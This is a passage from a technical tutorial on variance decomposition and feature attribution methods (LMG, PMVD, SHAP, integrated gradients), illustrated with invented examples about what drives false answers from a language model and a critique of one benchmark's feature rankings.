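The 0.08 comes from the half of the orders in which depth enters before rarity. In those orders, depth explains 0.16 of the variance through its correlation with rarity. This behaviour is known as Shapley's joke. Iooss and Prieur worked out the simplest case, in which the outcome equals one input and a second input only correlates with it at ρ. The second input's share is then ρ²/2. At a correlation of 0.8 that is 32%, which is the portion of rarity's 0.25 that goes to depth here.

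A tiny coefficient gives almost the same result as a coefficient of zero. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give an example with two inputs whose coefficients are 1 and a third whose coefficient is 0.001. The third input has a correlation of 0.9 with one of the others. Its Shapley effect is 20% of the variance, while its proportional marginal effect (the non-linear counterpart of a PMVD share) is 0.00005%.

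An analyst can spot the problem by comparing how much a factor explains when it enters the regression first with how much it adds when it enters last. Depth explains 0.16 alone but adds nothing once rarity is in the regression, so everything it explains comes from its correlation with the other factors.

LMG's defenders can reply that the 0.08 is a precaution, which is how Grömping sees LMG's levelling of correlated factors. In the no-effect case, if credit follows the causal order, depth should get 0 if it is a by-product of rarity, and 0.16 if it is the root cause and works through the other factor, as in the earlier variant with answer length. A team that reports LMG's 0.08 will be wrong by 0.08 in either case, while a team that reports PMVD's zero will be either exactly right or wrong by 0.16.

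This argument is reasonable for a team that knows nothing about the causal order. It's much weaker in the running example, where the team doesn't need to guard against the possibility that reasoning length causes rarity, because it can't.

If we drop factors that aren't statistically significant before calculating LMG, weak factors that pass the test can still get large shares. Suppose depth's coefficient were 0.03 instead of 0. With 10,000 answers it would just pass the usual significance test, and its share would jump from zero to 25% of R². PMVD would give it 0.3%. Cho and Joseph make the same objection to an earlier method that screens the inputs before calculating Shapley effects.

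PMVD and proportional marginal effects avoid that jump, but they are sensitive to measurement error in rarity, which can give depth a nonzero coefficient. They also tend to favour whichever correlated factor already looks stronger. Herin and colleagues illustrate this with two correlated inputs whose coefficients are 10 and 1, plus an independent third input. The first input gets about 98% of the variance at almost any correlation, whereas Shapley effects approach an even split between the first two as their correlation nears 1. The 98% is right if the coefficients are right, but when two factors are almost perfectly correlated, the data contain little information about their separate coefficients.

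Proportional marginal effects were also designed for computer simulations without random noise. In noisy data, the estimated loss from removing a useless factor is rarely exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore screen the factors first and divide the variance only among those that remain, which also reduces computation. If 5 of 20 factors pass, the final step needs 32 subsets instead of about a million. They prove that useless factors that pass the screen don't change the true shares, provided that only one smallest set of factors predicts as well as the full set. However, the screen may remove a factor with a weak but real effect, which then gets a share of exactly zero.

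### Blame for a factor that helps

In the helpful-depth case, more reasoning reduces falsity, yet depth receives 0.0464 of the variance under LMG, or 15.6% of R².

Shares of variance have no sign because adding a factor to a regression can't lower R², whether the factor raises or lowers the outcome. Grömping considers non-negative shares indispensable, so the missing sign follows from a property that most users want. Shares lack a sign even when the factors are uncorrelated. When the team set depth by lottery, depth accounted for 8% of the explained variance with a coefficient of −0.2, and it would have accounted for the same 8% with a coefficient of +0.2.

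When causes are correlated, LMG can also average two results that point in opposite directions. If depth enters before rarity, its coefficient is +0.28, so it looks harmful, and it explains 0.0784 of the variance. If it enters after rarity, its coefficient is −0.2, so it looks protective, and it adds 0.0144. Depth's share of the blame is the average of these two amounts, so about 84% of that share comes from the order in which depth stands in for rarity, and only 16% reflects its protective effect.

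The share is also a poor guide to what would happen if the team removed the variation in depth. If every question received the average amount of reasoning, and the coefficients are causal, the explained variance would rise from 0.298 to 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, all of it from the other two factors. Removing a factor with 15.6% of the explained variance would increase that variance by about half, because questions about obscure facts would lose their extra reasoning.

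The warning sign is depth's negative coefficient. Pratt's measure is also negative here because depth correlates positively with falsity. Under the lottery, however, the coefficient and the correlation are both negative, so Pratt's measure is positive even though depth still helps.

The remedy is to report the signed coefficient with the share, and preferably to state what a feasible change would do. For example, one could write that depth accounts for 16% of explained variance, and that one standard deviation more reasoning lowers falsity by 0.2 standard deviations.

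The team then has to defend the sign, which is harder than defending a share. The sign depends on controlling for the right factors, and it can come out wrong if the measure of rarity is noisy. Some factors have no single sign. In the earlier example, reasoning helped on obscure facts and misled the model on familiar ones, so the linear coefficient was zero although depth accounted for a quarter of the variance. In such cases the team should report the effect of depth separately for rare, average and common facts.

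### Counting the same factor twice

Suppose the team in the no-effect case accidentally includes rarity twice, under two names. The copy contains no new information, so R² stays at 0.34, but the LMG shares change:

| Copies of rarity (no-effect case, invented) | Share of each copy | Rarity in total | Phrasing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.09 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.197 | 0.09 | 0.053 |
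| 3 | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.09 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.223 | 0.09 | 0.027 |

A single copy of rarity enters before depth in half of the orders, but with two copies, at least one enters before depth in two thirds of the orders and is credited with the variance that rarity and depth could both explain. Rarity's total is therefore ⅔ × 0.25 + ⅓ × 0.09, or about 0.197.

Copying rarity increases its total blame but makes each copy look less important. With three copies of rarity, phrasing moves to the top, although nothing about phrasing has changed. Copying depth is worse, because it adds blame to a factor that has no effect. Two copies of depth together get 0.107, more than phrasing, and five get 0.133, or 39% of R². Teams can easily do something similar by recording reasoning tokens, reasoning steps and response time as separate factors, which shifts blame towards whatever they measured in the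 most ways.

Copies can also make an important factor seem negligible. Cho and Joseph consider a set of *p* perfectly correlated inputs, only two of which appear in the equation. Each input gets a Shapley effect of 1/*p*, so with 50 inputs, each gets 2%. A rule that drops everything below 5% would discard all of them, even though any one would predict the outcome perfectly. A small share shows that a factor is unimportant only if no other factor duplicates it.

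Exact copies have infinite variance inflation factors, and near-copies have very large ones. Another sign of duplication is that dropping one factor barely changes R² but sharply raises another factor's share, as here, where rarity's share rises from 0.098 to 0.170.

PMVD doesn't straightforwardly fix this, because a regression can't determine how to divide a coefficient of 0.5 between two identical columns. The extension by Herin and colleagues would assign 0.125 to each copy and nothing to depth. However, their proof that useless inputs get zero assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, which is false here. Cho and Joseph's condition also fails, because there are two smallest sets instead of one, each with a different copy of rarity.

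### Grouping and the Owen value

The usual remedy is to group the copies and enter the group into the regression as one factor. This restores the original shares of 0.17 for rarity, 0.09 for phrasing and 0.08 for depth. If the team also wants a share for each member, it can use the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. Four factors have 24 possible orders, and 12 of them keep the two copies of rarity together. Averaging over those 12 gives each copy 0.085, and their total of 0.17 no longer depends on the number of copies.

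Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, recommend the Owen value if something outside the regression determines the groups, and the Shapley value otherwise. This condition matters because the choice of groups changes depth's share. Suppose one copy of rarity comes from the training corpus and the other from the same server log as depth. Depth gets 0.04 if the team groups the factors by data source, 0.08 if it groups the two copies of rarity, and 0.053 if it uses no groups.

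The team should therefore choose the groups before it sees any shares, and it should group factors by what they measure. A high correlation isn't enough reason to group factors: rarity and depth correlate at 0.8, but combining them would hide the choice between adding documents and changing the reasoning budget. The three popularity measures that Zhang and colleagues compared correlate at only 0.26 to 0.41, but they could reasonably share a group in a study of rarity because a team would use them all for the same purpose.

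### Prompt length in PHRBench

A published ranking shows how hard overlapping factors are to interpret. *PHRBench*, from October 2026, tests how models respond when someone plants a false statement in the prompt. Its researchers trained 420 small decision trees on 24 features of each prompt. The aim was to predict how likely the prompt was to make a model correct the false statement and also reach the right answer. They then applied SHAP, a Shapley method that divides each individual prediction among its inputs, and ranked the features by the average absolute size of their contributions. Four of the features are lengths:

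| Rank among 24 features | Feature | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total prompt length | 20.75% |
| 2 | Length of the candidate answers | 8.78% |
| 3 | Question length | 8.76% |
| 11 | Length of the planted statement | 3.40% |

*PHRBench* defines total prompt length as the combined length of the other three. Any three of the four features determine the fourth, so together they contain only three features' worth of information.

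The paper doesn't report correlations among the features, so it is less clear how strongly the total overlaps with each part. If the three parts were uncorrelated and equally variable, the total would correlate with each at about 0.58. If one part varied much more than the others, its correlation with the total would be close to 1. Features that don't measure length may also overlap with the total. For example, entity count, which ranks fourth with 7.93%, probably rises with prompt length.

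Suppose, as an invented example, that the outcome depends only on question length, and that the three parts of the total length are uncorrelated and equally variable. LMG would then give question length 64%, total length 25%, and each of the two irrelevant parts about 6%. The total would get its 25% only because it includes the question. SHAP shares can behave differently, so this example doesn't show how much of the 20.75% arises this way, but it does show that a total can have a large share without mattering in its own right.

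Two features can be completely redundant without interacting. In the no-effect case, the two copies of rarity have no interaction because the equation is a simple sum, yet they carry the same information. Weak interactions between features therefore don't show that the features "decouple" and capture largely complementary information, as *PHRBench* infers. The largest interaction in the paper, 0.020 between total length and question length, also isn't obviously weak. If it's on the same scale as the main results, it is about a third of total length's average contribution of 0.061 and most of question length's 0.026.

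The ranking does support the more modest conclusion that the trained predictor relies heavily on length. The four shares add up to about 42%. This is an upper limit for length as a group, because contributions in opposite directions on the same prompt would partly cancel if the researchers added them before taking absolute values. The overlap is also no reason to doubt the predictor, which scored a successful prompt higher than an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time. But the ranking can't show whether total length matters more than question length, and the paper warns against reading the shares as causal effects.

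A simple check would be to remove total length, retrain the trees and see which features gain blame. The remaining 23 features would contain the same information about length. The new predictor might do slightly worse, because small trees need several splits to approximate a sum.

### Suppressors

A factor can also receive a share of the blame even if it is unrelated to the outcome on its own. Statisticians call such a factor a suppressor. It improves predictions by cancelling noise in another factor.

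Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with a minimal construction:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η, y = z

Here y is the outcome, z is the signal and η is unrelated noise. In an invented example, y is the accuracy of a model's answers about a person, which depends only on the person's lasting fame, z. The team measures fame by page views, x₁, but these also include a temporary surge from recent news, η. The team measures the news coverage separately as x₂. The news appeared after the model's training, so it does not affect the answers.

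Suppose z and η are independent and each has a variance of 1. Page views then have a variance of 2, half of it signal, so they explain 50% of the variance in accuracy. News coverage alone explains nothing. But subtracting news coverage from page views leaves z, which predicts accuracy perfectly:

x₁ − x₂ = (z + η) − η = z = y

The joint R² is 1, twice the sum of the separate ones. The methods divide it very differently:

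| Method | Page views | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| First-in | 0.50 | 0 |
| Last-in | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| LMG | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PMVD | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pratt's measure | 1.00 | 0 |

PMVD assigns the suppressor an even larger share than LMG does. The exclusion property doesn't prevent this, because the suppressor's coefficient is negative, not zero. A careless reader might take the negative sign to mean that being in the news makes a model's answers about someone less accurate.

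Similar mistakes are possible in medicine. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good predictor uses sex to correct the marker, so a clinician may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting on a suppressor can't change the real outcome. More news coverage would raise x₁ and x₂ equally, so neither the prediction nor the accuracy of the answers would change.

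An analyst should suspect a suppressor when a factor has almost no correlation with the outcome but a sizeable coefficient, or when it explains more after the other factors than it does alone. With two factors, the joint R² exceeds the sum of the separate ones by

−2·β₁·β₂·ρ − ρ²·(β₁² + β₂²)

The surplus can be positive only if the cross term 2·β₁·β₂·ρ is negative. In the helpful-depth case the surplus is −0.064, so it gives no warning. If rarity and depth correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the surplus would be +0.02, even though depth has a real effect. A positive surplus is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a factor is a suppressor.

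One remedy is to score each factor by its covariance with the model's prediction, known as the linear activation pattern. In the example, page views score 1 and recent news scores 0. This fits what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, the requirement that a method credit a factor only if it is associated with the outcome.

But the pattern can overlook or misrepresent a real cause. In a linear regression, a factor's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome. In the helpful-depth case, this covariance is +0.28 for depth, so the pattern makes a helpful factor look harmful. In the earlier variant, where depth's coefficient is −0.48 and its correlation with falsity is zero, the pattern would give depth no importance even though it prevents many errors. The association requirement suits a search for factors correlated with the outcome, but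 it is too strict for a search for causes.

A team that knows how the noise arises can do better by subtracting the news surge from page views before the analysis and entering the corrected measure as a single factor. This requires knowing that news coverage affects the measurement but not the answers. The regression can't establish that, because a suppressor and a real cause whose effect is masked can produce the same coefficients and correlations. An experiment can tell them apart. Changing the reasoning budget would change falsity if depth is a masked cause, but not if it is a suppressor.

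## Attributing outputs to input features with SHAP and related methods

The shares so far describe whole batches of answers. A user who complains about one answer may want to know why the team's regression rated it as risky, and the most common tool for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for one answer and the average prediction, and divides it among the factors. A factor that lowers the prediction gets a negative share.

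### How SHAP divides one prediction

SHAP treats the factors as players in a game and gives each one its Shapley value. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) lists the four axioms that determine this value. The players' values add up to the total, players with identical contributions get identical values, a player that contributes nothing gets zero, and if two games are added together, each player's values are added too.

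These axioms determine the division once every subset of factors has a value, but they don't supply the values. The regression needs numbers for rarity, phrasing and depth before it can predict anything, so SHAP needs a rule for what it predicts when only some of them are known. There are two main rules:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here f is the fitted equation, x is the answer being explained and S is the set of known factors. The conditional rule averages the prediction over answers that share the known values. The interventional rule, which many papers call "marginal", also fixes the known factors but draws the others from their overall distribution, independently of the known ones.

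In the no-effect case, the equation predicts a falsity of 0.5 for an answer with average phrasing and with rarity and depth both one standard deviation above average. The average prediction is 0.

| Known factors (no-effect case, invented) | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rarity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depth | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rarity and depth | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rules differ only when depth is known and rarity is not. Answers with this depth of reasoning have an average rarity of 0.8, so the conditional rule predicts 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The interventional rule leaves rarity at its overall average of 0, so it predicts 0.

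Averaging over the two orders of entry, conditional SHAP gives rarity (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and depth (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. Interventional SHAP gives rarity 0.5 and depth 0. For this single prediction, conditional SHAP therefore splits the credit between the two correlated features.

In any linear equation, a factor's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Conditional SHAP values mix the factors together. In the helpful-depth case, if the factors are normally distributed, they are

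rarity's part = 0.52 × rarity − 0.24 × depth

depth's part = 0.08 × rarity + 0.04 × depth

The next table compares two answers about equally obscure facts, one with reasoning one standard deviation longer than average and one with reasoning one standard deviation shorter.

| Helpful-depth case (invented) | Prediction | Interventional: rarity, depth | Conditional: rarity, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
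| Rare fact, long reasoning | 0.40 | 0.60, −0.20 | 0.28, +0.12 |
| Rare fact, short reasoning | 0.80 | 0.60, +0.20 | 0.76, +0.04 |

Conditional SHAP assigns blame to the long reasoning in the first answer, although that reasoning lowered the prediction. It assigns little blame to the short reasoning in the second, although reasoning of average length would have lowered that prediction by 0.2. These values make sense as measures of what reasoning length indicates about an answer, because someone who learns only that the reasoning was long should expect a rarer fact and a worse answer. They would mislead anyone who wanted to know how depth changes the equation's output.

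### From single predictions back to shares of variance

SHAP and the methods for dividing R² are closely related. To see this, calculate the covariance between a factor's SHAP value and the prediction across all answers. (Covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means.)

Start with conditional SHAP. The prediction f can be split into two parts:

f = E[f | X_S] + remainder

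The remainder averages zero at every value of X_S, so it is uncorrelated with anything computed from X_S. This means that

Cov(E[f | X_S], f) = Var(E[f | X_S])

A factor's conditional SHAP value is an average, over orders of entry, of the differences E[f | X_S and X_j] − E[f | X_S]. Its covariance with f is therefore the same average of the differences

Var(E[f | X_S and X_j]) − Var(E[f | X_S])

The covariance between a factor's conditional SHAP value and the model output f is the factor's Shapley effect, measured in units of variance. In a linear regression with normally distributed factors and a standardised outcome, Var(E[f | X_S]) is the R² of a regression on the factors in S, so the covariance is the factor's LMG share.

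The helpful-depth numbers confirm this. Rarity's covariance with the prediction is 0.44 and depth's is 0.28, the same as their correlations with falsity. The formulas above then give

rarity: 0.52 × 0.44 − 0.24 × 0.28 = 0.1616

depth: 0.08 × 0.44 + 0.04 × 0.28 = 0.0464

Interventional SHAP is simpler because, in a linear equation, depth's SHAP value is its coefficient times depth. That value's covariance with the prediction is therefore the coefficient times depth's correlation with falsity. This is Pratt's measure, which is 0.264 for rarity and −0.056 for depth. Phrasing gets 0.09 under either version of SHAP. Both sets of covariances add up to the explained variance of 0.298, because the SHAP values for each answer add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

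In a linear regression, choosing between LMG and Pratt's measure is the same as choosing between conditional and interventional SHAP. Other weights on the feature orders also work, as long as they are the same for every answer. For example, PMVD's weights turn the covariances into PMVD shares.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, values each set of factors by how closely E[f | X_S] reproduces the full prediction, measured by squared error, and divides the improvement with a Shapley method. This squared error equals Var(f) − Var(E[f | X_S]), so the result is again the Shapley effect. Gnasso also supplies confidence intervals, which most estimators lack. In simulations with 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

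Published SHAP rankings usually average the absolute SHAP values instead, as *PHRBench* does. This gives different percentages:

| Helpful-depth case (invented) | Rarity | Phrasing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP, average absolute size | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Conditional SHAP, covariance (LMG) | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Interventional SHAP, average absolute size | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Interventional SHAP, covariance (Pratt) | 89% | 30% | −19% |

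Taking absolute values removes the sign that interventional SHAP preserved for each answer, so the chart gives depth 18% of the importance without showing that it helps. A bar chart of average absolute SHAP values is therefore not a division of variance, and its percentages aren't comparable with LMG shares.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach, because one can calculate how steeply the output changes with each input. The slope at a single point can be misleading. If a risk score has levelled off near its maximum, its slope there is almost zero, even for the input that drove it up. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

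IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x

Integrated gradients divides f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at a baseline x′, among the input features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces the method to Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously. Because integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, it doesn't work on decision trees.

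In a linear equation, each factor's slope equals its coefficient everywhere. With the average answer as the baseline, integrated gradients therefore gives rarity 0.5 and depth 0 in the no-effect case, the same as interventional SHAP. The covariance of each factor's attribution with the prediction is then also Pratt's measure. Integrated gradients doesn't use the correlations among the inputs, so a factor that the equation doesn't include always gets zero.

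Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ when a model is non-linear. Suppose a model's output equals rarity² × phrasing, both inputs are 1, and both baselines are 0. If missing inputs are set to their baselines, Shapley values give each input ½, because the output is 0 unless both inputs are present. Integrated gradients gives rarity ⅔ and phrasing ⅓, because the output is twice as sensitive to rarity along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

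The baseline affects an attribution as much as the method does. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the predictor x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input from a baseline of (0, 0), but assigns everything to x₂ from a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ has changed. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines.

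A default baseline can therefore distort the attribution. Many implementations use zero, which on the team's raw log scale for depth means one reasoning token. If that is three standard deviations below average, the long-reasoning answer from the helpful-depth case is four standard deviations above the baseline, and depth's part is −0.8 instead of −0.2. A team can avoid depending on a single baseline by averaging over baselines drawn from its own data.

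### The dispute over missing factors

The disagreement between conditional and interventional SHAP dates from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional SHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined a conditional value function but calculated the interventional one, which is much easier. They justified this shortcut by assuming that the features were independent.

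In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that the shortcut of assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and they developed better approximations of the conditional values. Judged against the conditional values, the interventional values of 0.5 and 0 in the no-effect case would be wrong.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should use interventional expectations, originally treated as an approximation, instead of the conditional expectations in its definition. Their example is a predictor that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Conditional SHAP attributes ¼ to each input, while interventional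 SHAP attributes the whole ½ to the first.

Their causal argument for the interventional rule concerns the computation inside the predictor. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into the predictor to represent it. Entering a different number for depth changes the output only through the equation, and doesn't make the fact any rarer. The other inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves, regardless of the number that was changed.

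Conditional SHAP can credit an input the model doesn't use, even though the Shapley axioms give nothing to a player that contributes nothing, because the axioms apply to the value function rather than the predictor. Under the conditional rule, an unused input such as depth contributes to the value function because knowing it changes the expected prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular version of SHAP, since each version is the unique Shapley value of a different game. In their test on data from diabetes patients, the fitted linear model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but conditional SHAP still gave those seven non-zero values.

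Conditional SHAP is also harder to calculate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so an analyst has to approximate it for each subset of features. Averaging over logged answers with the same values fails for continuous factors. If no two answers have the same rarity, phrasing or depth, any one of these values identifies the answer. The factor that enters first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives each of the three a third. For the same reason, all ten features in the diabetes data got identical values when Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise. Averaging over similar answers helps, but the results depend on how similar they have to be.

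The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it relies on predictions for combinations of features that never occur. Suppose half the facts in a set of logs are rare and always get long reasoning, while the other half are common and always get short reasoning. A predictor correctly outputs 1 for the first kind and 0 for the second. The other two combinations never appear in the logs, but the predictor might still output 5 for a rare fact with short reasoning and 0 for a common fact with long reasoning.

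| Output for rare fact, short reasoning (never seen) | Interventional: rarity, depth | Conditional: rarity, depth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5, −1.0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The values are for a rare fact with long reasoning. Whether interventional SHAP counts long reasoning as helpful depends on a number that was never checked against data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises such methods in general for overemphasising the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a stronger argument, that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That argument seems to assume its conclusion, because Janzing and colleagues also use valid probabilities, but for the event of someone setting an input instead of observing it.

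Gnasso thinks the two versions estimate different quantities and neither is always preferable. An auditor who wants to know what a predictor does with its inputs should use the interventional version and check how often it relies on unusual combinations of inputs. Someone who wants to know which factors carry information about the prediction should use the conditional version. Relying on unusual combinations is less risky for a linear regression than for a flexible predictor, provided the effects really are linear.

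Readers often can't tell which version a paper used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for decision trees, use the interventional version by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper state which version it uses.

Aas and colleagues also propose summing the values of dependent features and explaining the prediction by groups, which avoids the split. Under either rule, rarity and depth together get 0.5 in the no-effect example and 0.4 in the first helpful-depth example. The combined value is uncontroversial, but it doesn't help the team choose between more documents and more reasoning.

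### Causal and asymmetric versions

Interventional SHAP measures how an equation's output changes when someone changes its inputs, ignoring any effects the inputs have on each other. A team choosing a repair needs to account for those effects, since making a fact less rare may also shorten the reasoning. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes them in the value function by setting the known factors to their values and letting their effects spread to the other factors, so each factor gets credit for both its direct and indirect effects.

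This requires a causal diagram. Suppose rarity causes long reasoning in the helpful-depth case. Setting rarity to 1 then raises expected depth to 0.8, so the prediction becomes 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44. Setting depth to 1 leaves rarity at its average, so the prediction becomes −0.2. With both set to 1, it is 0.4. Rarity's value is (0.44 + 0.60)/2 = 0.52, and depth's is (−0.20 − 0.04)/2 = −0.12.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) cites another proposal from 2020, asymmetric Shapley values. These keep the conditional rule but average only over orders that follow the causal order, so here rarity enters first.

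| Version (helpful-depth case, rare fact with long reasoning) | Rarity | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Causal, if rarity causes depth | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Asymmetric, rarity first | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Conditional | 0.28 | +0.12 |

Every row adds up to 0.40. If the subject matter causes both rarity and long reasoning, setting one doesn't change the other, so the causal version gives the same values as the interventional one.

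*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes causal Shapley values as arguably the true causal effects on the output, but they are only as good as the diagram and the equation. They also average rarity's total effect of 0.44 and its direct effect of 0.60 to get 0.52, and no single repair changes falsity by that amount. The two effects are more useful separately for choosing a repair.

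### Rankings that change on retraining

Even after a team has chosen a version of SHAP, it may get a different ranking each time it trains the predictor. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no complete solution for some correlated features. They consider a training procedure that produces a different predictor on each run, and three properties that a ranking of features might have:

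- It is *faithful* if it agrees with the importances in the predictor, such as average absolute SHAP values.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every run.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes a condition called the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one run ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

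To prove the theorem, suppose a ranking of prompt features were faithful, stable and complete. Since it is complete, it must put question length above answer length or the reverse; say it puts question length first. Since it is stable, it does so for every run. But in some run answer length is more important, so a faithful ranking would have to put answer length first for that run, which is a contradiction. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

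The argument depends mostly on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues argue holds whenever two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Each feature then ranks above the other in half of the runs. Their clearest real example is a breast cancer dataset in which a tumour's worst perimeter and worst area correlate at 0.98. Across 50 predictors trained with XGBoost, which builds sequences of decision trees, the order of the two features flipped at a rate of 48%.

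To see how common this is, they trained 20 XGBoost predictors on each of 77 public datasets and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the predictors. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

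One unstable pair is enough to count toward the 68%, so that figure doesn't mean that most rankings are mostly unreliable. Larger datasets also have more pairs that could be unstable. But the survey could easily miss pairs near the threshold, so the true rate by this definition may well be higher.

Correlation alone doesn't produce the flips in ranking. In Lending Club loan data, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but each pair's ranking was stable because one feature was clearly more important. The paper's subtitle, which rules out such rankings "under collinearity", is therefore broader than the theorem.

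The helpful-depth case is another exception. Interventional SHAP ranks rarity above depth because rarity's coefficient is 0.6 and depth's is 0.2. Even with only 100 answers, that gap is about 4.5 standard errors. If the coefficients were 0.35 and 0.25, a new sample of 100 answers would reverse the order about a third of the time, while a sample of 10,000 almost never would. An ordinary regression also gives the same coefficients every time it is run on the same data. XGBoost gave the same ranking in all 50 runs when Caraker and colleagues turned off its random sampling of rows and columns.

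The theorem is more relevant to flexible predictors with nearly duplicate features. In *PHRBench*, the features ranked second and third are both lengths, and their shares differ by only 0.02 percentage points. Any randomness in retraining could easily swap their ranks.

### Averaging over retrained predictors

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many predictors, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the difference is too small to trust. Reporting ties gives up completeness. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 predictors cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

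Close pairs of features need many more predictors. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 predictors. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50, so every average of 50 may have used the same predictors. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 to lower the rate to 5%.

The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the company uses one particular predictor. To debug that predictor, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Even stable values can be wrong. If the measure of rarity is noisy, the SHAP values for all 25 predictors may assign too much blame to depth.

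Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't remove the problem for interchangeable features. Caraker and colleagues prove this for features with equal causal effects and symmetrical places in the causal diagram. Their experimental test of this is less informative because, as they acknowledge, it used the interventional rather than conditional mode of a standard SHAP package. It is also unclear how different two effects must be for the ranking to become stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the coefficients, the flip rate is 48% in one of their tables and zero in another.

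### Explaining the regression or the language model

In the running example, SHAP explains the team's regression, which is much simpler than the language model. If an answer has a falsity of 2.0 and the regression predicted 0.5, SHAP divides the 0.5 among the input features and leaves the other 1.5 unexplained. Such gaps are normal. In the no-effect case, the regression explains 34% of the variance, so a typical answer is about 0.8 standard deviations from its prediction. A SHAP chart for a user's complaint should therefore show the actual score next to the predicted one.

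The same methods can explain the language model directly, but the inputs are then the words of the prompt, and the output might be the probability of a false answer. Of the three factors, only phrasing is in the prompt, so SHAP cannot credit rarity, which is a property of the training data, or reasoning length, which is a property of the model's output.

Suppose a user asks when an obscure novelist won a prize that the novelist never won. The team treats the name and the wording as two players. As a baseline it uses a neutral question about a famous novelist who never won the prize either, and it runs the model many times on each combination:

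| Prompt (invented) | False answers |
|---|---|
| Obscure novelist, question presupposes the prize | 90% |
| Obscure novelist, neutral question | 30% |
| Famous novelist, question presupposes the prize | 20% |
| Famous novelist, neutral question | 10% |

The obscure name adds 20 points with neutral wording and 70 with the presupposition, for an average of 45. The presupposition adds 10 points with the famous name and 60 with the obscure one, for an average of 35. The two averages add up to the 80-point difference from the baseline.

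This is the version of SHAP that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, which replaces missing inputs with baseline values. It involves no regression, and the result doesn't depend on whether obscure names and leading questions tend to occur together in live traffic. The causal argument of Janzing and colleagues is also strongest here, because the prompt causes the answer and the team can change the prompt. But the 45 points don't measure the effect of rarity alone, since the two names may also differ in length, familiarity and what else the model associates with them.

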